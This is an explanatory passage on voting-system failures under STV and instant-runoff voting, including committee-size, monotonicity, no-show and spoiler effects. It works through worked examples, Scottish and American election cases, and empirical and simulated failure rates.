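With two seats, the quota falls to 168, and A exceeds it as soon as C is eliminated. A then has 192 votes, a surplus of 24, so each of A's ballots transfers at 24/192, or one-eighth, of its value.

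| Stage | A | B | C | D | Exhausted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 135 | 143 | 109 | 114 | – |
| After C drops out | 192 | 155 | – | 154 | – |
| After A's surplus moves | 168 | 162.5 | – | 163.375 | 7.125 |
| After B drops out | 168 | – | – | 250.5 | 82.5 |

A and D win the two seats. B would win if there were only one seat, but with two, B loses to D by less than one vote. This is a committee-size failure, in which a candidate who would win with some number of seats loses with more seats on the same ballots.

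With three seats, the quota is 126. A and B both reach it on first choices, and after their surpluses are transferred, C has 124.4 votes and D has 123.3. D is eliminated and A, B and C win, although D wins a seat when there are only two.

Something similar happened in the apportionment of the US House of Representatives. In 1880 the chief clerk of the census office noticed that Alabama would get eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300.

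McCune and Graham-Squire also found committee-size failures in real ballots. In East Dunbartonshire Ward 4 in 2017, Labour won none of the four seats but would have won one if there had been only three. In Moray Ward 3 the same year, the candidate who would have won a one-seat election would have lost a three-seat election. These comparisons are hypothetical, since parties and voters might have behaved differently with a different number of seats.

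### Upward, downward and no-show failure with two seats

The 501-voter election also has the three failures familiar from IRV:

| Change to the ballots | First to drop out | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| None | C | A and D |
| 6 voters who rank D, A, C put A first | D | B and C |
| 6 voters who rank B, C, A put C first | D | B and C |
| 35 voters who rank B, C, A stay at home | B | A and C |

The first change is an upward failure, because A moves up on six ballots and loses the seat. Those six voters originally ranked D and A as their top two, and both won. If they only swapped the two, both would lose. If A and D belonged to the same party, that party would lose both seats. McCune and Graham-Squire found no real election with a failure this severe.

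The second change is a downward monotonicity failure. B has six fewer first choices but wins a seat, because D now drops out before C and 59 of D's ballots go to B.

The third is a no-show failure. The 35 absentees rank C second and leave D off their ballots, so they do better when C takes D's seat. To avoid comparing whole sets of winners, McCune and Graham-Squire count a no-show failure only if the absence of voters who prefer X to Y replaces Y with X and changes no other winner. Here, A wins a seat either way.

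### Why the compromise candidate misses out

With two seats, the 100-voter election ends after one round. The quota is 34, R has 37 first choices and L has 36, so both win. C has 27 and is not elected, despite being able to beat either of them head to head.

Aziz and Lee (2017), in *The Expanding Approvals Rule*, describe proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) as the main reason for calling STV proportional. The British philosopher Michael Dummett set out this principle in 1984. A group of voters is a solid coalition for a set of candidates if every voter in the group ranks every candidate in the set above every candidate outside it. The voters may disagree about the order within the set. PSC requires that a solid coalition with at least m quotas of voters gets at least m winners from its set, or the whole set if the set has fewer than m candidates.

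STV satisfies PSC because a solid coalition's votes stay with its candidates as long as any of them is still in the race. Each winner from the coalition uses up at most one quota of those votes, so while the coalition has fewer than m winners, its remaining candidates together hold at least one quota. If only one of them is left, that candidate has a quota and wins. The voters outside the coalition are too few to fill its share of the seats, because S + 1 quotas exceed the number of ballots.

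In the 100-voter election, L's supporters form a solid coalition for L alone, and R's supporters form one for R alone. Each group is larger than the Droop quota, so every rule that satisfies PSC with that quota must elect L and R. With the larger Hare quota, n/S (50 here), PSC would allow any two of the three candidates to win. One reason to use the Droop quota, according to Aziz and Lee, is that it gives a slight majority of voters a slight majority of the seats.

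In the 501-voter election, by contrast, no group of voters who share the same two or three favourites reaches the quota of 168. PSC therefore allows any two candidates to win, so it did not require B to lose.

A voter who ranks even one outsider among a party's candidates no longer belongs to the party's solid coalition, which weakens PSC's guarantee. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) shows that STV still protects groups with such voters. Each different outsider ranked this way reduces the group's guaranteed seats by at most one, and no rule can guarantee a smaller loss in general. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) proves that STV also satisfies a condition stronger than PSC that two newer proportional rules fail.

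### When a compromise candidate does win

The result for C depends on both rivals having a quota of first choices. If only one does, that candidate's surplus can help the compromise candidate, as the ballots from Alaska's 2022 special election show. With two seats, the quota would have been 62,861. Mary Peltola had 75,799 first choices, so about 17 percent of each of her ballots' value would have transferred, giving Nick Begich 8,092 votes and Sarah Palin 793. Begich, who was eliminated first under IRV, would then have led Palin by 61,902 to 59,766 and won the second seat.

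Adding seats also lowers the quota. With three seats and 100 voters it is 26, so C's 27 first choices would guarantee C a seat however many other candidates stood.

A majoritarian rule could instead elect the Condorcet committee, a set of winners who would each beat every loser head to head. For two seats in the 100-voter election, this is C and R, because both beat L. But this council would have no one from the side of the 36 voters who rank L first. The case for C is strongest when one person must represent everybody. If L and R both have seats, they can look for compromises themselves.

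Because of this conflict, no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one seat, satisfy PSC with the Droop quota, and avoid committee-size failures. In the 100-voter election, a rule with the first two properties must elect C when there is one seat, but L and R when there are two. Duncan Black gave a similar example, in which one seat should go to the candidate in the middle but two should go to a moderate from each side.

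### Avoiding committee-size failure

A proportional rule can avoid this failure. *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) presents the first rules known to do so while satisfying proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC). The simplest approach uses an existing proportional rule to eliminate candidates one at a time. It applies the rule with one seat fewer than there are candidates and eliminates the one who does not win. It then repeats this with the remaining candidates until only the required number is left.

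In the 501-voter election, STV with one seat elects B, who beats C by 262 votes to 224. With two seats, it elects B and C. Once D is removed from every ballot, B has 202 first choices, C has 156 and A has 143, and B's surplus then lifts C over the quota. With three seats, it elects A, B and C, so no candidate in this election loses a place when a seat is added.

Aziz and colleagues also propose a more direct rule, which gives each seat in turn to whichever group of like-minded voters is most underrepresented. *A House Monotone, Coherent, and Droop Proportional Ranked Candidate Voting Method* (2025) presents another proportional rule with the same property.

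A rule that must keep its existing winners when a seat is added is less able to choose different kinds of winner for different numbers of seats. Keeping them matters little for a council with a fixed number of seats, where nobody compares the result with that of a larger or smaller council. It matters more to, for example, an awards panel that has not yet decided how many prizes to give.

### Winning by giving away 17 votes

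In a one-seat election, upward, downward and no-show failures all require a change in the order in which candidates are eliminated. With several seats, a change in when a candidate reaches the quota can be enough to cause them.

Aberdeenshire Ward 9 had four seats and five candidates in 2017, so only one candidate lost. This was Morgan, who had 415 of the 5,515 first choices. The quota was 1,104. Owen had 2,258 votes, a surplus of 1,154, and Davidson had 1,087, 17 short of the quota. About 617 votes of Owen's surplus went to Davidson, who needed only 17. Most of these then transferred to other candidates as Davidson's own surplus. Morgan finished with 836 votes to Kahanov-Kloppert's 844 and was eliminated.

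If 17 of the voters who ranked Morgan first and Davidson second had swapped the two, Davidson would have had exactly 1,104 votes at the start and won a seat immediately. Owen's surplus would have skipped Davidson, and 453 of those votes would have gone straight to Morgan. Kahanov-Kloppert would have dropped out with 815 votes to Morgan's 851, and Morgan would have won the last seat.

Davidson's involvement made the difference because, in the actual count, Davidson's surplus was transferred according to the next choices of all Davidson's supporters, including those who had ranked Davidson first. Davidson's supporters favoured Kahanov-Kloppert more than Owen's supporters did. Morgan had only 7.5 percent of first choices, whereas in a three-candidate IRV count only the leader in first choices can win by losing votes.

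### One ballot in Shetland

Shetland Ward 7 also had four seats and five candidates in 2017. The quota was 299 votes, and Campbell had exactly that many first choices. Smith and Wishart were well above the quota, and Westlake beat Valente to the last seat by 271.12 votes to 268.35.

One voter had ranked Campbell first, Valente second and Westlake last. Without that ballot, the quota would still have been 299, but Campbell would have had 298. Campbell would therefore have received 66 votes from Smith's surplus and passed nearly all of them on, giving Valente 22.3 and Westlake 26.0. In the actual count, these votes skipped Campbell and gave Valente about 20.3 and Westlake 26.7. Valente would have won the seat by 270.34 to 270.22 if this person had not voted, but their ballot gave it to Westlake, their last choice.

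The 2022 election in West Lothian Ward 7 had a no-show failure. Paul, a Labour candidate, exceeded the quota by nine votes, and 7.08 of these went to Sullivan, also of Labour, who beat the Conservative Fairbairn by about two votes. If ten people who ranked Paul first and Fairbairn second had stayed at home, the quota would have fallen by two and Paul's surplus from nine to one. Candidates would have been elected and eliminated in the same rounds until the decisive one. There, Sullivan would have lost most of the 7.08 votes, and Fairbairn would have won by about four.

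Votes for Paul still passed to Paul's running mate, even though these ten voters wanted a Conservative next. The Scottish rules transfer a winner's surplus in proportion to the next choices on all the winner's ballots, so ten extra ballots for Paul increased the value that every other Paul ballot passed on.

### Edinburgh's six spoilers

A change in timing can also turn a very weak candidate into a spoiler. In Edinburgh's Ward 5 in 2022, ten candidates stood for four seats, and Brubach and colleagues found that each of the six losers was a spoiler. One of them, the independent McNamara, had the fewest first choices, 17 of 13,416. Apart from ties, a one-seat election cannot have such a spoiler.

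| Removed from the ballots | Quota | Nicolson reaches the quota in | Last seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,684 | Round 7 | Bandel (Green) beats Wood (Liberal Democrat), 2,383.7 to 2,337.8 |
| Herring (Conservative) | 2,677 | Round 4 | Wood beats Bandel, 2,382.5 to 2,336.0 |
| Wood | 2,681 | Round 2 | Bandel loses to Munro-Brian (Labour), 2,108.4 to 2,218.0 |

In the actual count, much depended on Nicolson of the Scottish National Party (SNP), who was 0.6 of a vote short of the quota when Munro-Brian was eliminated. About 253 votes then went from Munro-Brian to Nicolson, creating a large surplus, of which Bandel received 158 votes and Wood 28. Including direct transfers from Munro-Brian, Bandel gained 612 votes and Wood 538.

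With Herring off the ballots, Nicolson reached the quota three rounds earlier and had a surplus of only about one vote. When Munro-Brian was eliminated, the transferred ballots therefore skipped Nicolson. Bandel gained 558 votes and Wood 561, which was enough for Wood to win the seat. Removing any other loser except Wood had the same effect, presumably because almost any change to the ballots gave Nicolson the missing fraction of a vote sooner or lowered the quota.

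"Spoiler" is a slightly misleading word for some of these candidates, since it suggests that they took votes from someone similar. Brubach and colleagues found 66 spoilers in the Scottish elections they studied. In 39 percent of these cases, the spoiler's own supporters preferred the actual winner to the candidate who would have won without the spoiler, so they benefited from their favourite standing.

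### Meek's method

Removing a spoiler lowers the quota, because some voters rank only that candidate and their ballots no longer count as valid votes. Every winner's surplus then grows, which can change who gets the last seat. When Brubach and colleagues removed the spoiler but kept the original quota, the spoiler effect disappeared in 15 of the 66 cases.

Meek's method, a version of STV that some places in New Zealand use for local elections, differs from the Scottish rules in two ways:

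- **The quota changes during the count.** When ballots become exhausted, the method recalculates the quota from the votes still in play.
- **Winners can go on receiving votes.** A winner keeps just enough of each ballot's value to hold one quota and passes on the rest. If more ballots arrive or the quota falls, the winner keeps a smaller share of every ballot.

*Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (Heitzmann, 2026) compares the two methods on Perth and Kinross Ward 9, which elected three councillors in 2012. The Scottish quota was 923. Livingstone won a seat on first choices, and Anderson, of the SNP, later passed the quota by 0.37 of a vote. From then on, only that surplus could transfer from Anderson's ballots, and Anderson could receive no more votes.

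When Dundas was eliminated, 39.5 votes that would have gone to Anderson next left the count instead, because the voters had not ranked the other SNP candidate, Lumsden. Lumsden was then eliminated, 14.19 votes behind Alan Jack, who won the last seat.

Under Meek's method, Anderson would have received those 39.5 votes and passed on more of every ballot, including many that ranked Lumsden next. The quota would have fallen from 922.25 to 833.5 as ballots became exhausted. The share of each ballot that Livingstone kept would have fallen from 83 percent to no more than 75 percent. Lumsden would have beaten Jack by 856.94 to 810.07.

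One voter could have reversed the Scottish result. If someone who ranked Anderson first and Jack second had swapped them, Anderson would have missed the quota in that round, and Jack would have lost the seat by gaining a first choice. Whether Lumsden deserved the seat is less clear. Heitzmann considers both candidates competitive and notes that the two methods usually elect the same people.

Meek's method removes some spoilers because it counts votes as if a candidate eliminated early had never stood. It drops ballots that rank only that candidate from the total, then recalculates the quota and the share of each vote that winners keep. Ties and rounding aside, the first candidate eliminated therefore cannot be a spoiler.

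In the Scottish data, the number of elections with spoilers fell from 49 under the Scottish rules to 24 under Meek's method. The candidate with the fewest first choices was a spoiler in nine elections under the Scottish rules and in one under Meek's. That candidate is not always the first to be eliminated, because a surplus may lift them above another candidate. The remaining spoilers are mostly strong losers who change the order of elimination, as L does in the 100-voter election. In 92 percent of the Meek cases, the spoiler's voters preferred the candidate who would have won without the spoiler.

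The drawback is that the winners' shares depend on one another, so officials need a computer to work them out.

### Adding clones to real ballots

To test vote splitting, Brubach and colleagues added a clone of one candidate at a time to the ballots of 999 Scottish elections. The clone appeared next to the original on every ballot that ranked the original. In the hardest test, it was just above the original on about half of those ballots and just below on the rest. They compared STV with two other ways of filling S seats. Bloc voting elects the S candidates whom the most voters rank in their top S, and the single non-transferable vote elects the S candidates with the most first choices.

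The table gives the number of elections in which a clone could have each effect in the hardest test:

| Effect of the clone | Scottish STV | Meek's method | Bloc voting | Single non-transferable vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A losing candidate wins and the clone does not | 0 | 0 | 136 | 0 |
| A winner and the clone both lose | 0 | 0 | 89 | 793 |
| A winner keeps the seat, the clone loses and other winners change | 36 | 11 | 23 | 0 |
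| A winner and the clone both win | 259 | 320 | 990 | 301 |

Under either version of STV, a party could not have made an opponent lose a seat by persuading a similar candidate to stand, and a losing candidate could not have won by recruiting one.

The last row makes STV look worse than it is, because parties often nominate fewer candidates than their support would justify. In 32 of the elections, a party's only candidate received more than 1.75 quotas of first choices, so a second candidate could well have won. Any proportional rule must allow a clone to take a seat from another candidate. Suppose 70 of 100 voters support A and 30 support B, with two seats. A and B win. If A has a clone, A's supporters make up more than two quotas of 34, so PSC requires that A and the clone take both seats. B won a seat in the first case only because A's supporters, who were entitled to both, had no second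 candidate.

### Whether spoilers make the result less proportional

The spoilers in the Scottish elections did not cause any measurable loss of proportionality. For each of the 66 cases, Brubach and colleagues compared the actual winners with those who would have won without the spoiler. They tested both sets against three standards, each with the Droop quota and the Hare quota:

- **PSC**, as defined above.
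- **Local stability**, which forbids a quota of voters from all preferring the same loser to every winner.
- **Rank-EJR+**, which concerns groups large enough to deserve m seats whose members all rank some loser among their top r choices. At least one member of such a group must have at least m winners among their own top r.

The sets of winners with and without the spoiler on the ballots both passed every test. STV guarantees only the first standard, and not all the tests were easy to pass, since in most of these elections fewer than half of the possible sets of winners satisfied local stability.

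The result is reassuring about large groups of voters, but not about every party's share of seats. The spoiler just swapped one member of a party for another in only five of the 66 cases, and in some of the others it cut a party's seats from two to one. The tests set a minimum number of seats for each group, and often no group needs the disputed last seat to reach its minimum.

Ward 7 of Highland council, which had four seats in 2012, is an extreme example. Rattray, a Liberal Democrat, beat Fletcher of the SNP by about one-hundredth of a vote in the second-last round and went on to win a seat. If the Conservative Rous, who had 65 first choices, had not been on the ballots, Fletcher would have won that seat instead. The SNP's two candidates had 1,048 first choices between them, or 1.61 quotas, and Rattray had 0.55 of a quota, so neither party had enough first choices to guarantee it the disputed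 seat.

### Whether a proportional rule can be monotonic

STV is proportional but not monotonic, and nobody knows whether a rule can be both. Douglas Woodall, a mathematician who studied STV, called the search for such a rule "a major unsolved problem" in 1997. Peters (2024), in *Candidate Monotonicity and Proportionality for Lotteries and Non-Resolute Rules*, asks whether any rule always satisfies proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) and also ensures that a winner who moves up on a ballot still wins. The question was open in October 2024, and no published proof or counterexample appears to have settled it by December 2026.

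Monotonicity and PSC are each easy to achieve without the other. A method that the Swedish mathematician Lars Edvard Phragmén helped develop is monotonic but fails PSC. Each voter's support builds up at the same rate behind their first choice until that candidate has enough for a seat, then moves to their next choice. In an example from Peters, 15 voters fill three seats. Ten of them share a set of five favourites but spread their first choices evenly, while the other five all rank the same two candidates on top. The five voters fill two seats before any of the ten's candidates has enough support, so two-thirds of the voters get only one seat.

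Under Aziz and Lee's expanding approvals rule, voters at first support only their top choice. A candidate wins if their supporters together still have a quota of votes, and the supporters then give up that quota. Whenever no more candidates can win, voters also support their next choice. The rule satisfies PSC and a weaker kind of monotonicity that STV fails, but a winner can still lose by moving up on ballots. In the Scottish data, it also had spoilers in many more elections than STV did.

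Peters found two partial solutions, both using the Hare quota. The first is a rule that lists every set of winners allowed by PSC. If a candidate in one of those sets moves up on a ballot, that candidate will still be in at least one listed set. This guarantee is weak because the list can be long. In the 100-voter election with two seats, the list contains all three possible pairs, so the rule eliminates none of them.

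The second solution is a lottery based on Phragmén's method. Voters spend their votes as before, but the process stops when they have spent two seats' worth. The fraction of a seat that each candidate has collected by then is that candidate's chance of winning. In the 100-voter election, R has a 74 percent chance, L has 72 and C has 54. The lottery elects L and R with probability 46 percent, C and R with 28 percent, and L and C with 26 percent. Moving a candidate up on a ballot never lowers that candidate's chance, and every pair the lottery can elect satisfies PSC.

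Few electorates would accept choosing their councillors by lottery, and a candidate who has just gained support can still lose in a particular draw. Woodall's question remains unanswered for ordinary elections that produce one definite set of winners.

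## How often the failures occur in real and simulated elections

Every rule described so far fails on some set of ballots, and how much this matters depends on how often such ballots occur. Published estimates of how often instant-runoff voting (IRV) fails upward monotonicity range from zero to 51 percent of elections.

Much of the variation in reported failure rates comes from which elections researchers count. McCune and Graham-Squire describe a search of IRV elections in San Francisco and Alameda County, California, between 2008 and 2016, plus Burlington's 2009 mayoral election. Only the Burlington election had an upward monotonicity failure. That is a failure rate of 0.7 percent among all 135 elections, 2.7 percent among the 37 that went past the first round, and 7.7 percent among the 13 with three competitive candidates.

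All three percentages are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. A city deciding whether to adopt IRV needs the failure rate across all elections, because it wants to know how many of its own would go wrong. The rate among elections that needed eliminations is a better measure of how well the eliminations work, since an election where a candidate has a majority of first choices cannot fail in any of these ways. For a candidate already in a close three-way race, only the rate among such races is relevant.

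### American elections with one seat

In a 2023 paper, David McCune and Jennifer Wilson compared spoilers under first-past-the-post (FPTP) and instant-runoff voting (IRV), using ballots from 170 American city and state elections. Two of the elections (1.2 percent) had a spoiler under IRV. They also simulated elections by drawing ballots at random from the real ones, and again found few IRV spoilers.

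For *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, Graham-Squire and McCune collected every set of ballots they could get from American elections in which nobody had a majority of first choices. They obtained 182 sets, including 41 from New York City, 32 from San Francisco and 26 from Minneapolis. They then used computer programs to search for ways to change the result by removing losing candidates or by altering, shortening or deleting ballots.

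| Failure | Elections | Percent of 182 |
|---|---|---|
| IRV passed over the Condorcet winner | 2 | 1.1 |
| Removing one or more losers changes the winner | 3 | 1.6 |
| Upward monotonicity failure | 3 | 1.6 |
| Downward monotonicity failure | 2 | 1.1 |
| No-show failure | 1 | 0.5 |
| A loser wins if some voters who prefer that loser to the winner rank the loser first | 7 | 3.8 |
| At least one of the above | 8 | 4.4 |

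These counts come from the paper's descriptions of the eight elections, which include three cases of upward failure and seven of the tactical failure in the second-last row. The paper's summary table lists lower rates for both, 1.1 percent and 3.3 percent respectively.

All the spoilers and upward failures among the 182 elections occurred in Alaska's 2022 special election, the 2021 Minneapolis council race and the Burlington election. The 182 do not include Oakland's 2022 school board election, which had both an upward and a downward failure. Adding Oakland gives about the same rates as McCune and Graham-Squire's later figures of 2.2 percent for upward failure and 1.6 percent for downward failure.

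These percentages are rough, since going from three cases to four raises the upward rate by a third. If the 182 elections were a random sample, three cases would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.3 and 4.7 percent. The searches can also miss failures. No simple test for monotonicity failure exists when ballots are incomplete, so the programs have to try changes, and a race with 35 candidates, like the one for mayor of Minneapolis in 2013, has billions of sets of losers that could be removed.

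On the other hand, some of the failures that the programs did find require an almost exact number of voters to change their ballots. The 2020 race for San Francisco's District 7 supervisor is one of the two downward failures. With three candidates left, Joel Engardio had 14,119 votes, Myrna Melgar 11,652 and Vilaska Nguyen 10,855. Nguyen was eliminated and Melgar beat Engardio. If 800 people who ranked Engardio first and Nguyen second had swapped the two, Melgar would have been eliminated by three votes and Engardio would have beaten Nguyen by 17,369 to 17,363. Engardio wins this way only if between 798 and 802 of these voters make the swap. The election counts as a failure even though IRV elected Melgar, who was the Condorcet winner and so had the best claim to the seat.

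The tactical failures need a similar caution. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, Pat McCarthy beat Shawn Bunney in the last round after Calvin Goings was eliminated. If between 14,792 and 26,481 of Bunney's supporters who preferred Goings to McCarthy had ranked Goings first, McCarthy would have been eliminated instead and Goings would have won. But McCarthy was the Condorcet winner, as the IRV winner was in four of the seven elections in that row. Voters could in theory have manipulated the count in those four elections, but success would have made the result worse by the majority's own rankings.

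Researchers have used larger collections of ballots mostly for other purposes. Fox and Bruyns used 421 American elections, of which 419 had a Condorcet winner. In 228 of the 421, or 54 percent, a candidate had a majority of first choices. If a similar share of all American IRV elections end in the first round, the 1.6 percent rates in the table correspond to about 0.8 percent of all elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, used 538 American elections, 536 of which had a Condorcet winner. They discuss two in which IRV elected someone else. If there were no others, IRV failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 0.4 percent of the elections that had one.

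Several studies report low rates, but they share much of their data and so don't independently confirm one another. Of the 170 elections in the spoiler comparison, 147 are also among the 182 elections, and the known failures come from the same few cities and states. McCune and McCune found that in more than 200 American ranked elections, the choice of voting method changed the winner less often than theory suggests.

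### How much more often first-past-the-post has spoilers

With three candidates and no ties, a spoiler exists exactly when the winner is not the Condorcet winner. If a rival would beat the winner head to head, the third candidate is a spoiler, because that rival would win if the third candidate were removed. If the winner would beat both rivals head to head, removing either one doesn't change the result.

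*Ranked-choice voting and the spoiler effect* (Miller, 2023) proves that every three-candidate election with a spoiler under IRV also has one under FPTP, by going through the eight possible patterns of first-choice order and head-to-head results. If FPTP has no spoiler, the candidate with the most first choices is the Condorcet winner. That candidate cannot come last, and so reaches the final round under IRV and wins it. Data on three-candidate elections can therefore show how large IRV's advantage is, but cannot show that FPTP has fewer spoilers.

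IRV and FPTP would have chosen different winners in 26 of the 361 elections mentioned earlier. Whenever this happens, the IRV winner beats the FPTP winner in the last round, so the candidate who dropped out is a spoiler under FPTP. At least 7 percent of the 361 elections would therefore have had an FPTP spoiler.

Miller had a much larger sample, the 2,642 contests for English seats in the British general elections from 1992 to 2010. Nearly all were effectively between Labour, the Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats. The voters had named only one candidate, so he filled in second choices from national surveys taken at each election. He found spoilers in 11.3 percent of the contests under FPTP and 4.6 percent under IRV. Both figures depend heavily on how strong the third-placed candidate was:

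| Third-placed candidate's share | Contests with spoilers, FPTP | Contests with spoilers, IRV |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 7 percent | None | None |
| About 10 to 25 percent | About 5 to 15 percent | About 1 to 8 percent |
| Higher still | Well over half | Half or more |

IRV's advantage is therefore greatest when the third candidate is fairly weak, and it nearly disappears when the three are close together. This is to be expected, because IRV deals with minor candidates by eliminating them, and a third-placed candidate close behind the other two is much more likely to be a compromise candidate who would have beaten either of them head-to-head.

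Under FPTP, Labour candidates were spoilers in 6.2 percent of the contests, Liberal Democrats in 3.6 percent and Conservatives in 3.0 percent. Under IRV, Conservatives were spoilers in 2.8 percent, Labour candidates in 1.7 percent and Liberal Democrats in none. The Liberal Democrats were the party in the middle and often came third. Most of the IRV spoiler cases were therefore probably center squeezes, in which a Labour or Conservative candidate kept out a Liberal Democrat who would have beaten the winner.

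The most widely quoted comparison comes from the mathematicians Volić, Schultz and McCune, who wrote in The Conversation that FPTP produced a spoiler "up to 15 times more often" than IRV. They and their colleagues had analyzed about 2,000 ranked elections from the United States, Australia and Scotland, along with 60 million simulated ones. According to the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, they generated the simulated voters from the Cooperative Election Study, the survey also used for the state-by-state simulations described earlier.

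The article does not give the two rates behind the ratio. A ratio of 15 could mean 15 percent against 1 percent, which is a serious difference, or 1.5 percent against 0.1 percent, which matters little in practice. "Up to" means that 15 is the largest ratio found. Miller's English figures give a ratio of about 2.5.

The mixture of elections probably affects the ratio too. Wellesley College's *Studying RCV methods with real election data*, which presents the study's results, lists 567 American elections, 327 Australian and 1,128 Scottish, so more than half came from Scotland. Nearly all the Scottish elections filled several seats, and parties often nominated more than one candidate. Suppose a party's two candidates have 20 and 18 percent of first choices and a rival party's only candidate has 25. If there were one seat, FPTP would give it to the rival, and each running mate could be a spoiler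 for the other. IRV would transfer votes between them. In a real FPTP election, the party would have nominated only one candidate.

The researchers recognized this problem, so they also tested versions of the Scottish ballots with one candidate per party, chosen in eight different ways. Even so, the Scottish elections are a poor guide to one-seat contests, because only 13 of the 1,128 had a candidate with a majority of first choices, compared with more than half of Fox and Bruyns's American elections.

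Volić and his colleagues found that IRV and Condorcet methods usually elect the same candidate, and that cases like Alaska's, where IRV does not elect the Condorcet winner, occur less than 1 percent of the time. IVN's *Why Mathematicians Love Ranked Choice Voting* (2025) quotes their report as finding Condorcet methods the most resistant to spoilers. This is to be expected, because with three candidates a Condorcet method can have a spoiler only when there is no Condorcet winner.

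### Judging one system by another's ballots

Nearly all the evidence on FPTP spoilers comes from ballots cast under other voting systems. The American and Scottish voters could rank several candidates, so they and their parties had less reason to avoid spoilers through tactical voting, primaries and withdrawals. Recounting IRV ballots under FPTP rules therefore probably shows more spoilers than FPTP would have produced.

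The recount is still useful because it measures how often FPTP would go wrong if everyone voted sincerely and no candidate withdrew, and so how often voters and parties would have a problem to work around.

Miller's English data have the opposite weakness. The voters had already adapted to FPTP, so some supporters of the third party in each district had presumably voted for one of the leading two. The first choices in his counts therefore understate support for the weaker candidates, and the counts probably miss some races that were closer to a three-way contest than they looked.

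The French study described earlier is still the best evidence on how FPTP voters behave when a third candidate stands, but it covers only districts near a qualifying threshold, so it cannot provide an overall rate either.

### Scottish elections with several seats

Scotland has the most useful records for the single transferable vote (STV), because its councils publish complete ballots for hundreds of wards. McCune and Graham-Squire searched 1,079 council elections, of which 1,049 had more than one seat. They found at least one upward, downward, no-show or committee-size failure in 62, or 5.7 percent. Each kind appeared in roughly 1 to 4 percent of the elections, with upward failure in about 2 percent.

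These were the first such failures documented in real multi-seat elections, mainly because of a lack of data. Ireland and Malta have used STV for about a century, but nobody had previously had a large set of complete multi-seat ballots to search. Earlier estimates for multi-seat elections relied on polls or partial results, and put the rate of upward failure at close to zero.

The Scottish rate for any failure is higher than the rate in the 182 American elections, four of which (2.2 percent) had an upward, downward or no-show failure. The two rates are not quite comparable, because a committee-size failure is impossible with one seat and the quota gives STV additional ways to fail. The American set also leaves out every election that ended in the first round, while the Scottish set includes whatever elections the researchers could get.

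Brubach and colleagues counted spoilers in 999 of the Scottish elections. They left out those with one seat and those with only one losing candidate, where a spoiler is impossible because removing the loser leaves the same winners. They then ran the same ballots through other rules, several of them new to this comparison:

- **Top-k IRV** eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes, as IRV does, until the number left equals the number of seats.
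- **Sequential IRV** fills one seat by IRV, removes the winner from all the ballots, and runs IRV again for the next seat.
- **The minimax Condorcet committee** is the set of candidates who would each beat everyone outside it, or the nearest the ballots allow.
- **Chamberlin–Courant** scores a set of winners by how highly each voter ranks the member of the set that the voter likes best.

Some rules need a convention for candidates a voter left off the ballot. In the table, "generous" means those candidates get credit for the next open place on the ballot, and "strict" means they get nothing.

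| Rule | Aim | Elections with a spoiler | Spoilers in total | Elections where the candidate with the fewest first choices was a spoiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax Condorcet committee | Majority | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Top-k IRV | Partly proportional | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Meek's STV | Proportional | 24 | 24 | 1 |
| Sequential IRV | Majority | 27 | 27 | 1 |
| Borda count, strict | Majority | 44 | 68 | 18 |
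| Scottish STV | Proportional | 49 | 66 | 9 |
| Chamberlin–Courant, strict | Proportional | 64 | 120 | 47 |
| Bloc voting | Majority | 66 | 116 | 36 |
| Chamberlin–Courant, generous | Proportional | 102 | 171 | 49 |
| Single non-transferable vote | Partly proportional | 105 | 159 | 27 |
| Expanding approvals, strict | Proportional | 125 | 239 | 52 |
| Borda count, generous | Majority | 165 | 224 | 65 |
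| Expanding approvals, generous | Proportional | 215 | 386 | 81 |

Whether a rule is proportional or favours majorities is a poor guide to how often it has spoilers. Proportional rules had spoilers in 24 to 215 elections, depending on the rule, and rules that favour majorities had them in 4 to 165. The most resistant rules either eliminate candidates one at a time or compare them in pairs.

Top-k IRV is Scottish STV without the quota, so surplus votes are never transferred. It has spoilers in 6 elections, compared with 49 under Scottish STV. This suggests that most spoilers under Scottish STV come from the timing of surplus transfers, as in Edinburgh's Ward 5. The two rules elected the same people in 862 of the 1,070 multi-seat elections in the full collection. But top-k IRV does not guarantee proportional results, because a party whose votes are concentrated on one popular candidate can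 lose seats that the surplus would have won for its other candidates.

The ballots also reflect the voting rule in use. Scottish parties decide how many candidates to nominate with STV in mind, whereas under bloc voting a large party would nominate one for each seat. Brubach and colleagues warn that voters, candidates and parties might behave differently under a majoritarian rule, and they regard their results as most reliable for proportional rules like STV.

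The denominator also matters in elections with several seats. In Scottish STV elections, part of the ward's result depended on a losing candidate in 49 of 999 cases, or 4.9 percent. Only one seat was affected each time, so the share of council seats that could have been different is 49 of 3,473, or 1.4 percent. Of the 4,006 losing candidates, 66 were spoilers, or 1.6 percent, which is the relevant figure for someone worried that standing for election might do harm.

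### Simulated elections

Theorists began estimating failure rates long before researchers had many real ballots. They had to assume something about how voters' rankings are distributed, and three assumptions are common:

- Under the **impartial culture**, each voter picks one of the possible rankings at random, independently of everyone else.
- Under the **impartial anonymous culture**, every way of dividing the electorate among the rankings is equally likely.
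- In a **spatial model**, like those used earlier, voters rank candidates by distance.

The table gives the main results for three-candidate IRV elections. Most are from McCune and Graham-Squire's survey of earlier work.

| Failure | Voters | Percent of elections |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | Impartial anonymous culture | 4.5 |
| Upward | The same, with only left-right rankings | 1.7 |
| Upward | Spatial model | Under 1 |
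| Upward | Spatial model, three candidates almost tied | 51 |
| Upward | English first choices, second choices from surveys | 1.4 |
| Upward | The same, extremely close contests only | 33 |
| Downward | Impartial anonymous culture | 2.0 |
| No-show | Impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture | 4.1 to 5.6 |
| No-show | Spatial model | 0.4 to 0.5 |

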